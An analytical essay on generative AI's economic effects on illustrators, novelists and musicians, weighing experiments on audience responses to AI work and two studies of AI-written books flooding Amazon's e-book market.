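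These employers know the machine's work is worse, but they put a low value on quality because other people bear most of the loss. Suppose the magazine has no competitors, so readers who dislike the AI pictures keep subscribing. An AI image is then worth $550 to the magazine instead of $250. The editor would switch even if the AI image cost $340, because that would leave him with $210 instead of $200. Whether AI "can do the job" therefore depends on whose purpose the job serves, since the AI image meets the editor's needs but not his readers'.

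Even this leaves out buyers who want something passable for themselves. Doctorow (2023), for example, describes in *Plausible Sentence Generators* how he had a chatbot write a letter to get $439.85 from an airline. He says that no chatbot prose is good, "but there's demand for it".

The right response depends on why the employer chose AI. Better information about what AI can do would help a manager who was misled by a sales pitch, but it would not change the decision of an editor who has judged the AI image correctly. If the publisher has a monopoly, its readers would need an alternative.

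### What happens as models improve

The technology writer Daniel Miessler rejects Doctorow's premise in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*. He argues that most jobs are going away permanently, so the difficulty of rehiring people after a crash is the wrong thing to worry about. AI's rising scores on the Remote Labor Index support him on the direction of change, although AI still falls short of professionals on most projects.

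Better models make the salesman's pitch more accurate, but that doesn't help the illustrator. If an AI image costs $5 and is worth $500 to the editor, he comes out $495 ahead. An illustrator whose image is worth $600 to him then has to charge less than $105 to compete. She loses more than she did when the AI was poor, even though the editor makes no mistake. Doctorow says in the lecture that mass replacement would still be a problem if AI could do the work. His broader point, that it matters most whom a technology serves, does not depend on AI being bad.

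His warning about checkers could also still apply to better models. If AI makes an error in one picture out of 10 and the checker catches 90% of them, one picture in 100 goes out with an error. If a better model makes an error in one picture out of 100, the checker may become bored and catch only half, so one in 200 goes out with an error. The output is better, but the checker catches a smaller share of the errors and may still be blamed for the rest.

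### Telling the two mechanisms apart

A fall in an illustrator's or novelist's income could come from either mechanism. The table lists what to look for.

| | Market flooding | Managerial substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Many sellers add works and buyers choose among what they find. Nobody decides against a particular worker. | An employer or client decides to use AI in place of a person. |
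| Do losses reach workers whom no employer or client has dropped? | Yes, including self-published authors and independent musicians. | Mostly no, though dropped workers may compete for other people's commissions. |
| What does disclosure do? | It lets buyers avoid AI work, if they notice the label and care. | The payer already knows. It matters only if the payer's own customers object. |
| Is reversal possible? | No single buyer can reverse it. A platform can change its rules or ranking. | The payer can hire a person again, if the loss is visible and the person is still available. |
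| Which remedies fit? | Labels, filters and upload limits. | Contracts and collective bargaining. |

Disclosure can still affect substitution indirectly. In the magazine example, the editor would go back to the illustrator if a label lowered the value of the AI image by more than $45.

Managerial substitution can hurt workers who were not replaced, so their losses do not by themselves show market flooding. If several magazines drop their illustrators, those illustrators will seek work from publishers, and an illustrator who has never lost a client may have to lower her fees. Self-published novelists are a cleaner test of flooding because they have no employer or client to drop them.

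Upload limits would not help the garden center's illustrator, because the owner's AI picture is never put up for sale. The self-published novelist would not benefit from collective bargaining, having no contract with the people who upload machine-made thrillers. For workers who have an employer or client, Doctorow recommends sectoral bargaining, in which a union negotiates with all the major employers in an industry at once. Hollywood's writers did this in their 2023 strike, but he notes that American law has denied it to most workers since the 1940s. In the United States, freelance illustrators may also break antitrust law if they agree on fees together, because they are independent contractors.

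Doctorow opposes a new copyright over AI training. He thinks large companies would require artists to sign the right away, and he reports that big game studios already make voice actors begin recording sessions by granting permission to train AI on their voices. He prefers the US Copyright Office's position that purely AI-generated work can't have copyright. That gives a studio a reason to pay a person to design a character whose image it wants to control, but a garden center has little need for copyright in its newsletter.

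One common case that mixes the mechanisms is a platform that chooses what to promote. If a music service's software ranks AI tracks among all the others, musicians face market flooding. If its staff fill a popular playlist with AI tracks because those are cheaper, someone who pays for music has decided to use AI in place of musicians, which is substitution. Yet the musicians may have had no agreement guaranteeing them a place on the playlist, and they may see only a fall in plays. To tell flooding from substitution here, an outsider would need to know how the service chose the tracks.

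The other mixed case is a client who drafts copy with a chatbot. A bakery owner who used to pay a copywriter for her website text and now generates it has substituted a machine for a worker. When thousands of small clients do the same, each copywriter sees only fewer inquiries and can't trace the loss to a particular client, much as the novelist sees only fewer sales. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report falls of 20–50% in demand for skills such as writing and translation on online labor platforms, but a drop in job postings does not show what the clients did instead.

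## Experiments on whether audiences notice or mind AI work

A machine-made novel takes a sale from a human author only if somebody buys it, and an editor who switches to AI pictures loses nothing if readers keep reading. Experiments can isolate how audiences respond because the experimenter controls what people see and what they are told about who made it.

### Blind comparisons of writing

The human writers in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues had good working conditions. They had no deadline, and for each author they imitated, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of the scene to write. Three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were given the same material. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the books of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages the writers had to imitate.

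Readers chose which passage was closer to the author's style as well as which was better written. When the models worked from prompts alone, expert readers favored the human passages on style too, while general readers had no preference. After fine-tuning, both groups strongly favored the AI passages on style. On quality, the general readers' odds ratio of 5.42 after fine-tuning corresponds to a 70% chance of picking the AI passage in any one trial, and the experts' ratio of 1.87 to a 58% chance, so the preference for AI was less one-sided than the odds ratios suggest.

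Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing the habits that make AI prose recognizable. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts tended to reject the prompted passages that Pangram scored as most likely to be AI-written, partly because they were full of clichés, but general readers did not mind them.

However, the AI passages were judged against imitations by young writers, not against the imitated authors' own pages, which some readers might have recognized. A reader who preferred an AI imitation of Han Kang to a graduate student's could still want Han Kang's next novel.

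The follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, used the same 28 writers, 50 authors and three models, so it is not an independent replication. Its expert judges chose the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the models worked from prompts, but the AI passage in 62% of pairs after fine-tuning. Three experts judged each pair by majority vote, which exaggerates small preferences. If each of three independent judges has a 58% chance of choosing the AI passage, as in the first study, the majority chooses it about 62% of the time.

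The follow-up is more useful for the reasons people gave for their preferences. Its 131 lay judges praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. Experts wrote more about narrative voice and the effect of particular images. The researchers later interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them cases where they had preferred an AI passage or where a judge had preferred one to their own work. One writer was "pretty horrified". Another worried that they had looked mainly for readability and so had chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one.

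In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the newsletter writer Max Read doubts that blind tests measure preference at all. He was responding to a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. Read argues that people want to prefer human writing, so they choose the passage they guess is human. He thinks they often guess wrong because they mistake smooth prose for human writing and difficult prose for AI writing. He cites a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, whose participants correctly identified poems as human or AI only 46.6% of the time, which is below chance. If Read is right, readers who chose the AI passage would switch once they learned which one was human.

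### Spotting AI images and music

How well people recognize AI work depends heavily on which examples the experimenter picks. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 participants sorted images into real and AI-generated and got 54% right, barely better than guessing, but Pavão had deliberately chosen difficult cases. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs, but their accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%. A seller who generates many pictures and publishes only the most convincing will fool viewers more often than either average suggests.

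*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 308 listeners could tell AI songs from human ones. Each heard four pairs, with one song by an independent artist and one that a user had made with the AI music service Suno and posted on Reddit. When the songs were paired at random, listeners who picked one as AI were right 53% of the time, no better than chance. When the two songs closely resembled each other, they were right 66% of the time, probably because it is easier to hear what is odd about a voice when little else differs. Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years or already knew about AI music did better.

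Even these figures overstate how well listeners could identify AI songs. In 43% of answers, people thought that both songs or neither came from AI, or said that they couldn't tell. If those answers count as wrong, only about a third of all answers were right. Someone with a playlist on in the background also has no second song to compare and no particular reason to wonder whether AI made the music.

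### What a label changes

In an early experiment from 2023, when GPT-4 was new, ten professional content creators at a consulting firm wrote short advertisements and campaign messages, and GPT-4 wrote texts for the same briefs. About 1,200 online participants imagined that they were the client and said how satisfied they were with each text and what they would pay to use it. Participants who did not know how the texts had been written preferred GPT-4's. Those who knew that a human expert had written a text offered roughly 20% more for it than uninformed participants did, but learning that GPT-4 had written a text did not lower its value to them. Even with this information, participants rated GPT-4's texts at least as highly as the human ones. That counts against the strong version of Read's argument. It also bears on managerial substitution, although the participants, unlike real clients,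 were not spending real money.

In experiments with fiction and poetry, by contrast, people have rated writing lower when told that AI wrote it. Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, gave people the same text with different accounts of who wrote it. According to Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, they ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants and tried to prevent the lower ratings by varying the genre and characters, praising the AI's abilities, and giving it a name and a gender, but none of this reliably helped. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports an average fall in ratings of 6.2%, or about 0.3 points for a story that would otherwise score 5 out of 7.

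In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people each read one of two very short stories by Claude, with a line naming a human author, a line naming Claude, or no author line. Average ratings were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with none, and the differences were not statistically significant. The AI label lowered ratings by about 4% compared with the human one, which is close to the figure from the larger project, so the sample may have been too small to detect a penalty of that size. But that does not easily explain the low score for unlabeled stories, and Todasco and Cesare consider it possible that there is no penalty.

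The labels did change people's estimates of how long the stories took to write, which were about 148 minutes for human-labeled stories and 6 minutes for AI-labeled ones. People who imagined more effort enjoyed the stories more. Todasco and Cesare excluded another 43 people who, minutes after reading the label, could not remember who the author was, though shoppers who overlook a label would not be deterred by it.

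Suspicion can also harm human creators. Dolan reports that participants judged award-winning human stories just as harshly when they believed the writer had used AI as a tool. Wu and Holmes found that an AI label reduced engagement even with human-made music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites work on the "Replicant Effect", a loss of trust that appears when people believe they are reading a mix of AI and human writing. The problem resembles Akerlof's market for used cars, in which honest sellers suffer because buyers can't tell them apart from the rest.

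### Lower ratings, same spending

People may rate a story lower when they know AI wrote it and still pay as much for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown and gave it to 654 people. Half believed Brown had written it, and half knew it came from ChatGPT. The experimenters stopped the story partway through and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. Readers got the ending if their offer was at least as high as a randomly drawn price. They paid that price rather than their offer, so they had no reason to understate what the ending was worth to them.

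The AI label lowered ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, with the largest drops in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But the average offer, about 18 cents, differed by only 0.2 cents between the groups, and offers of work were also almost the same. More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing. They rated the AI-labeled story much lower, but offered about the same as similar people who thought Brown was the author.

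The experiment may understate resistance to AI, because all the participants had already read half the story and wanted to know how it ended, unlike a shopper looking at a label on a book cover. Still, it gives reason to doubt surveys in which people say they would never buy AI work.

The evidence on music is mixed. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement had fans of pop and electronic dance music judge human and AI songs. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) reports that listeners who didn't know the source preferred the AI songs, but that disclosure lowered their wish to hear a song again and the amount they would pay, mainly among pop listeners. Hedrih's *An "AI" label fails to trigger negative bias* (2025) describes the opposite effect of labelling in Singapore, where participants heard only AI-generated pop songs and reported more happiness, interest and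 awe when the label named AI as the composer.

The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) may reconcile some of this. In its three studies, 88% of consumers said they preferred human-made music in general, but the preference disappeared within 60 seconds of listening. Listeners who enjoyed an AI song were still 15–25% less willing to endorse it. That reluctance should make it harder for an AI act to build a following. It would do less to protect musicians who depend on pooled payment, because a private play counts as much as one by a devoted fan.

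### How skilled illustrators come to make weaker work

The weak work in these experiments came from models, but skilled people can also produce weaker work when they use AI, even without a manager lowering standards. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) recruited 219 professional and student artists in China to illustrate scenes from novels. All of them drew a first picture without AI. For the second, 168 had free access to an image generator called Tiamat, while a control group of 51 again worked without AI. The artists had up to 150 minutes for each picture, and the best pictures could win prizes of up to 10,000 yuan. Expert judges, who did not know which artists had used AI, scored the finished pictures and snapshots taken every 15 minutes.

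Artists who used AI averaged 53 points out of 100 after 15 minutes, a level that took them an hour without it. Their progress then slowed sharply, and after about an hour further work brought no measurable improvement. Among artists who used all 150 minutes, scores with and without AI were no longer clearly different.

These invented scores follow the same pattern:

| Minutes worked | Score without AI | Score with AI |
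|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 | 60 |
| 60 | 53 | 66 |
| 90 | 62 | 69 |
| 120 | 69 | 72 |
| 150 | 74 | 74 |

Suppose an illustrator keeps working as long as another half hour will add at least 5 points to her picture's score. Without AI, she works the full 150 minutes and scores 74. With AI, she stops after an hour, because the next half hour would add only 3 points, and scores 66. Her picture would be better with AI at any point before the 150-minute mark, but she hands in a worse one because she stops early. Stopping is still sensible, since it saves her 90 minutes.

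Chen and colleagues found that the artists behaved roughly like this. They were more likely to stop after 15 minutes that had brought little improvement, and this tendency was about equally strong with and without AI. So AI had apparently made extra effort less rewarding rather than making the artists lazier. Access to AI shortened the work by 24 minutes on average, and 77% of artists spent less time than they had on their first picture.

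Final quality was lower for 36% of artists, most of whom had also spent less time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to lost motivation, but if AI had made no difference, about half of the artists might have scored lower on the second picture by chance. Average quality rose slightly, though not significantly, and there were fewer poor pictures. The experiment therefore gives better support for the explanation of why a particular artist might stop early than for a general decline in quality. The participants were also young, averaging about 23, and only about a quarter had ever worked full-time in art or design.

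The prizes gave participants a reason to keep improving their work that a freelancer on a flat fee lacks. If an illustrator earns $400 for a picture whether it scores 66 or 74, saving an hour and a half is worth more to her than the 8 points, as long as the client doesn't complain. She could use the time to make more pictures, which would add to market flooding. Her client would also lose less by replacing her, because the gap between her work and a purely AI image has narrowed.

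AI can slow experts down. In a laboratory experiment described in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, 192 students designed a poster, first developing ideas and then carrying one out. AI improved everyone's ideas. In the second stage it helped students from other subjects, but design students who used it took 57% longer than those who didn't, and their work was no more creative. Video recordings showed them repeatedly revising as they tried to fit the AI's output into their own way of working. A magazine that gives its designers an image generator may therefore not see quick savings.

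### From a rating to a purchase

The logit formula shows the risk of turning a blind preference into a sales forecast. If readers choose an AI passage over a human one 70% of the time, the AI passage has about 2.3 times the weight. In the example of the shop with 100 human works and 1,000 AI works, each AI work had a tenth of a human work's weight, and the share of visitors who bought a human work fell from 50% to 33%. If each AI work instead had 2.3 times the weight of a human work, that share would fall to about 4%.

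This evidence doesn't justify expecting a collapse on that scale. Shoppers choose a novel by its author, cover and reviews before they read a page, and a 450-word passage can't show whether the plot holds together for 300 pages. In a forced choice, the reader can't reject both passages. The experimenter has also already found the human passage for the reader, which rules out congestion, possibly the main way that flooding hurts authors.

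Lower prices for AI work could hurt human authors even where disclosure helps them. Chakrabarty and colleagues could not test disclosure because their readers never learned who wrote what, but they point out that people might knowingly choose AI work if it were cheap enough. Suppose a reader values a human novel at $8 and a labeled AI novel at about $7.50, treating the 6.2% fall in ratings as an equal fall in dollar value. If the human novel costs $6 and the AI novel costs $2, she gains $2 from buying the human novel and $5.50 from buying the AI one. She would choose the human novel only if the label cut the AI novel's value to her by more than half.

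These experiments also complicate the premise that AI output is not good. Much of what people publish unedited from a single prompt is not good, but general readers who don't know that a machine wrote it may accept it anyway.

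## Evidence from Amazon's e-book market

Self-published novelists are the clearest test case for market flooding. Most of them sell through Amazon, where anyone can publish an e-book at almost no cost. Reimers and Waldfogel put Amazon's share of the global e-book market at over two-thirds.

Two teams have studied how Amazon's e-book market changed once AI could write whole books. Both found that AI added a huge number of titles and that most of these sell poorly. They seem to disagree about whether authors who write without AI have suffered. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per human-written book has fallen in most genres, while Reimers and Waldfogel found that established authors publish as much without AI as they did before and that readers gain a little.

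### Sales of AI-heavy novels

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (July 2026), Chakrabarty and colleagues studied self-published genre fiction, such as romance, thrillers and fantasy, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They left out titles that never reached the top 1.5 million in Amazon's sales ranking, because those had practically no sales. They randomly sampled 15,000 of the remaining titles, balanced by genre and release date, and found usable sales records for 14,419. They bought the texts or got them from authors and libraries.

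One of the five largest trade publishers gave the researchers daily sales, prices and ranks through June 2026. Their agreement forbids them to release these records, so outsiders can't check the results. Big publishers have an interest in evidence that AI harms authors, but the researchers drew the sample themselves, without regard to the books' contents.

Pangram, the detector from the reading experiments, labeled short stretches of every chapter as human or AI. A book's score is the percentage of stretches it did not label as human. The table shows how books at each level of AI text sold during their launch window, from the first pre-orders to 90 days after release.

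| AI text detected | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue | Share of the top 5% of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

On average, an AI-heavy book (one with over 25% AI text) sold a little more than half as many copies as a book with none. The pattern does not depend on the exact cutoff. When the cutoff is raised to 50%, AI-heavy books make up 15.0% of titles and 7.1% of revenue.

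False flags matter more for the middle group. In tests, the version of Pangram that Chakrabarty and colleagues used wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts. If a novel has 200 passages and each independently carries that risk, about 8% of novels written entirely by people would get at least one false flag and land in the middle group. False flags on more than a quarter of a book are far less likely. Missed AI text is harder to rule out, because Pangram caught only 3% of the fine-tuned passages in the reading experiment. Some books that appear human may therefore have been written by a fine-tuned model.

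The table pools more than three years of launches. AI-heavy books' share of quarterly sales in the sample rose from almost zero in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The sample covers only fiction published since 2023, nearly all of it self-published, so AI-heavy books' share of all the fiction that Amazon sells is probably much lower.

A few AI-heavy books were hits. Customers spent $643,000 on 80,431 copies of the most successful one in its first year, and $1.7 million on eight titles in the sample under one author name. These figures include Amazon's cut. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that AI can reshape a market "through scale rather than quality", but books like these evidently appealed to readers. A novel also counts as AI-heavy if a skilled author wrote 70% of it. The 11.3% of revenue therefore includes some books that were not weak, and the share that went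 to weak books must be smaller.

The successful AI-heavy books also share more phrasing with earlier books than the successful human books do. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for rare expressions, which they defined as runs of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. These expressions covered 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI-heavy books, 37.7% in the 50 top-earning human books, and 19.1% in 200 novels that had won or been finalists for literary awards. The two groups of bestsellers are much closer to each other than either is to the prizewinners, so reuse of familiar material seems to be mainly a feature of commercial genre fiction, and one that AI increases. This overlap does not show that a model copied any particular book.

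### Growth measured from an almost empty shelf

Chakrabarty and colleagues highlight that between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of titles making sales rose to 19.2 times its starting level, while the revenue they shared rose to only 8.9 times. A sample of this kind would show a similar gap without any AI, so the gap alone does not show that AI has left too many books dividing too little money.

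The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it had almost no books on sale in its first quarter. Suppose 100 new novels come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter, $200 in its second and $50 in each quarter after that. In the first quarter, 100 novels earn $100,000. By the thirteenth, 1,300 novels are on sale and they earn $175,000. The number of novels has grown 13-fold and revenue only 1.75-fold, so revenue per novel has dropped from $1,000 to about $135, even though each new novel earns exactly what earlier ones did and no author is worse off.

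The real catalog grew 38.3-fold over those 13 quarters, compared with the 13-fold growth that a constant flow of books would produce, so releases did accelerate. But the gap between title growth and revenue growth is weak evidence of what happened to a typical author.

The rankings have a similar problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues ranked the sampled books in each genre every week and recorded which made the top 25. Human books held about 88% of the places where AI-heavy books were rarest and about 63% where they were most common. But the list always has 25 places, so if an AI-heavy thriller reaches it by attracting people who would otherwise have watched television, it pushes a human thriller off without reducing that book's sales. Even if readers picked at random, the human share of the list would fall as the AI share of titles rose.

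These lists also rank only the sampled books, so they differ from the bestseller lists that shoppers see. Early on, they barely selected for sales because the sample was so small. The catalog grew 38.3-fold to 14,419 titles, so it must have started with about 380. Science fiction makes up 3.1% of the sample. At that share, it would have had about a dozen titles in early 2023, all of them in its "top 25".

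Over the whole period, human-written books made up 63% of titles but 73% of the top-selling 5%, so they did better than their share of titles would predict.

### The fall in revenue per human book

The study's best evidence of harm comes from comparing revenue per book for books released in 2023 and 2025. Chakrabarty and colleagues counted only revenue from each book's launch window, so every book had the same time on sale, and they included only books that sold at least one copy. They also made the comparison for human-written books alone, so that a mass of poorly selling AI books could not pull down the average.

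Revenue per human-written book fell in seven of the eight genre groups. It rose by 35% in the other group, fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror. AI had reached that group later and to a lesser extent than the others, so Chakrabarty and colleagues think a general market slump is unlikely to explain the fall in the other seven.

Their reasoning resembles difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. Fantasy is an imperfect unaffected group because it had some AI books too. It is also the only exception among the eight groups, so a shift in taste toward fantasy could produce the same pattern. The sample starts after the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show whether revenue in fantasy and the other genres moved together before AI arrived.

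The timing doesn't fit a steady effect either. Revenue per book rose in 2024 for human, lightly AI and AI-heavy books and then fell, while AI-heavy books became more common throughout. Flooding could explain this if it does little harm until it reaches a certain level, but in that case nearly all the evidence of harm comes from the 2025 books.

Average revenue in publishing also depends heavily on hits. Suppose a genre has 300 human-written books in a year, averaging $2,000 each, and one of them made $200,000. If the next year's books are the same except that the hit is missing, the average falls by a third, to about $1,340, even though the typical author has lost nothing. A fall in seven groups at once is less likely to be luck, but the size of the fall in any one group could easily be misleading.

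Authors who take up AI leave the human group, which changes its average revenue per book. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors whose earlier books had done badly were more likely to use AI. Their departure should raise the human average, whereas losing the more successful authors would have lowered it even if nobody's sales changed. This makes the fall that Chakrabarty and colleagues observed more striking.

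Revenue in the study is copies multiplied by price, which is only a rough guide to what authors earn. The sales records do not separate purchases from reading through Kindle Unlimited, which pays authors from a pool. Amazon has since renamed the service Kindle+ and, according to its self-publishing arm, Amazon KDP, added audiobooks, including some with synthetic narration.

In genres where more titles are in Kindle Unlimited, human books' lead over AI-heavy books in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller, after Chakrabarty and colleagues controlled for the month and the prevalence of AI. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unfamiliar book, so they may be more willing to try weak ones. However, people who mass-produce novels may also choose genres whose readers like subscriptions. The comparison covers only a handful of genre groups, and Chakrabarty and colleagues don't present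 the difference as an effect of Kindle Unlimited.

They describe all their comparisons as associational, but press coverage can easily omit that caution. *Fortune*, for example, described the flood as "coming at the expense of paychecks for human authors" in the headline of Rogelberg's *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (2026).

### Three times as many books

Reimers and Waldfogel studied the whole Amazon e-book store, including nonfiction. They counted new English-language titles by searching Amazon for each month and each of 30 categories. Releases stayed at roughly 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, and 3.1 times as many romances.

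This surge would not have shown up in the usual records at first. Registrations of ISBNs, the numbers that identify books in the trade, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, because many self-publishing authors don't get one. Self-published registrations then rose by 38.7% in 2025, according to figures that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite.

To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through Pangram. The table gives their yearly estimates. The number of books without AI is calculated from the two columns before it.

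| Year | New e-books | Share with AI detected | Books without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | close to 0 | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million |

Almost all the growth therefore came from books with AI text. The number of human books hardly changed, so an increase in human writing can't explain the lower revenue per human book.

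Reimers and Waldfogel found a much higher AI share than Chakrabarty and colleagues, who found some AI text in 37% of the genre fiction books they sampled. Fiction has less AI text than most nonfiction, and Reimers and Waldfogel included books that nobody buys, which Chakrabarty and colleagues left out. However, a preview can miss AI text that comes later in a book.

Reimers and Waldfogel could not observe sales, so they used the number of customer ratings each book had received, adjusted for how long it had been on sale, to estimate demand. In older data, ratings and sales had a correlation of about 0.6 after seven months. AI books got 61% fewer ratings than human books from the same category and month. They also had worse sales ranks and lower star ratings. A source can publish many titles and attract little interest from readers. In the January version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel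 described an author whose 456 titles in their data had received only 37 ratings in total.

AI books are used less than human books mostly because of who writes them. More than 40% of the 2023–2025 books by authors new to the market contained AI, compared with about 10% of those by authors who had published before. Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same person to separate the effect of AI from differences between authors. In 2025, AI books received about 78% fewer ratings than human books overall, but about 29% fewer when the same author wrote both. AI probably made those authors' books somewhat less appealing, but its larger effect was to let many people publish who would have found few readers anyway.

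The gap is also shrinking. In 2023, AI books as a whole received 89% fewer ratings than human books. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute individual authors' improvement to better technology rather than practice, because authors who had already published AI books did not do significantly better with their next one.

They then asked whether the newcomers had driven out established authors. Using every title in eight small categories, including economics and women-sleuth mysteries, they grouped authors by the month of their first book and tracked each group's output, adjusting for authors' tendency to publish less over time. Output from people who started between 2010 and 2022 held steady until mid-2023 and then rose. In the latest version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) add that these authors' output of books without AI stayed stable,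 so the increase came from books with AI.

### Why the estimated gain to readers has shrunk

The estimated benefit to readers has shrunk with each account of this research. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could raise consumer surplus by a quarter to a half in the long run. By May, their estimate was a 7% gain for 2025. In the abstract of the latest version, they give no percentage and call the gain "only modestly" positive.

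The main change from the January version was in what was compared. The January version had no AI detection, so it compared two hypothetical worlds, one in which all books came from the same process as those of 2020–2022 and one in which all came from the process of 2023–2025. The move from 3.6 million books to 6.7 million raised surplus by 21%. A doubling of output would raise it by 24% and a tripling by 53%, which is the source of the "a quarter to a half" estimate. This method attributed every difference between the two eras to AI.

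After identifying the AI books, the study estimated how much better off readers were with all of a year's new books than they would have been with only the human-written ones. The gain from AI books was 0.44% in 2023, 3.26% in 2024 and 7.23% in 2025. The 2025 gain was small given that AI more than doubled the number of new titles that year.

A change of comparison can't be the whole explanation. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a May summary by the research organization that issues the paper, describes the same comparison of eras as the January version but gives gains of only about 5% from the actual increase in books and 10% from a tripling. It does not explain why its figures are lower, so the January version's 21% gain is best set aside.

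The retitled version also replaces "quality" with "usage", a fairer name for what ratings measure. A novel can be excellent and have few readers.

The estimates of readers' gains also imply a loss to human authors, which Reimers and Waldfogel don't report. Their nested logit formula has a parameter for how closely books compete with one another rather than with television or sleep. They tried three values of it for 2025, and the fall in readership of human books can be calculated from each result.

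| How closely books compete | Gain to readers | Implied loss of readership for human books |
|---|---|---|
| Loosely (0.25) | 9.8% | 3–4% |
| Main estimate (0.443) | 7.2% | 5–6% |
| Closely (0.75) | 3.2% | 9–10% |

All three imply that AI books attracted about 12% of the readership of 2025's new books. This is close to AI-heavy novels' 12.1% share of copies sold in the other study, although the two figures cover different books and periods. The more closely books compete, the less readers gain from AI books and the more human authors lose. These losses follow from the formula's assumptions about how people choose, so they indicate a plausible size but do not confirm that the harm occurred.

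### Can both studies be right?

Authors' output can hold steady while their income per book falls. Suppose a romance novelist publishes three books a year and makes $1,000 on each. If flooding cuts that to $800, she may keep publishing three a year because she enjoys writing or has no better use for the time, and her income falls from $3,000 to $2,400. She may even use AI to save time and publish a fourth book, which would bring her income to $3,200. She would then be more productive by a count of titles, but she would still earn $200 less per book than before.

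The counts in Reimers and Waldfogel's study are also totals for groups of authors who started at the same time, so they can stay level if some members give up and others publish more. The groups include only people who had published before AI arrived, so the counts can't show whether the crowded store deterred would-be novelists from starting in 2025.

A more serious conflict is that, according to Reimers and Waldfogel, both the number and the usage of human books stayed roughly constant from year to year. If readers were turning from human books to AI books on a large scale, human books should have received fewer ratings.

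Part of the explanation may be that the average uses the logarithm of each book's ratings, which gives little weight to hits. If nine novels get 10 ratings each and a tenth gets 10,000, and the hit then loses half its readers, total readership falls by almost half. The logarithmic average falls only as much as if every book had lost about 7%. But the distribution of human books from obscure to popular looked similar in each year, which counts against large losses among the more popular books.

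The range of books matters more. Self-published genre fiction is one part of a store that also sells cookbooks, textbooks and novels from the major houses. Its readers go through many similar books and often pay by subscription, so flooding should hurt it most, and a loss there might not show up in an average over 30 categories. Prices could also explain some of the difference. If authors cut their prices to compete with cheap AI novels, revenue would fall while the number of readers and ratings stayed the same.

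Rating counts for the newest books are also partly projected. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how many ratings each book would have six years after release. For a book from late 2025, they extrapolated from its first few months on sale, using the rate at which older books were gaining ratings in early 2026. If interest in a book fades faster in a crowded store than it used to, this method would overstate how many ratings the newest books will get.

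A moderate loss among self-published genre authors, mostly since 2025, would fit both studies. Neither study supports the claim that AI books have driven human authors out of the market. The stable output of established authors doesn't show that they are unharmed, because neither study measured their annual income or the hours they worked to earn it.

### Pen names, publishers and Amazon's rules

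A romance writer who uses the name Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 AI-written novels in a single year under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. An average of about 250 copies a title would disappoint most authors, but it adds up when each book takes so little work. By November 2026 she had told the *Guardian* that her total since 2025 was 370, and was advising other authors not to disclose their use of AI, according to *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing tools.

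Publishing many AI-written books does not guarantee that they will all sell. Bill Johns has put 445 books written entirely by ChatGPT on sale at Amazon, and some have never sold a copy (Krass, *AI-Assisted Writing*).

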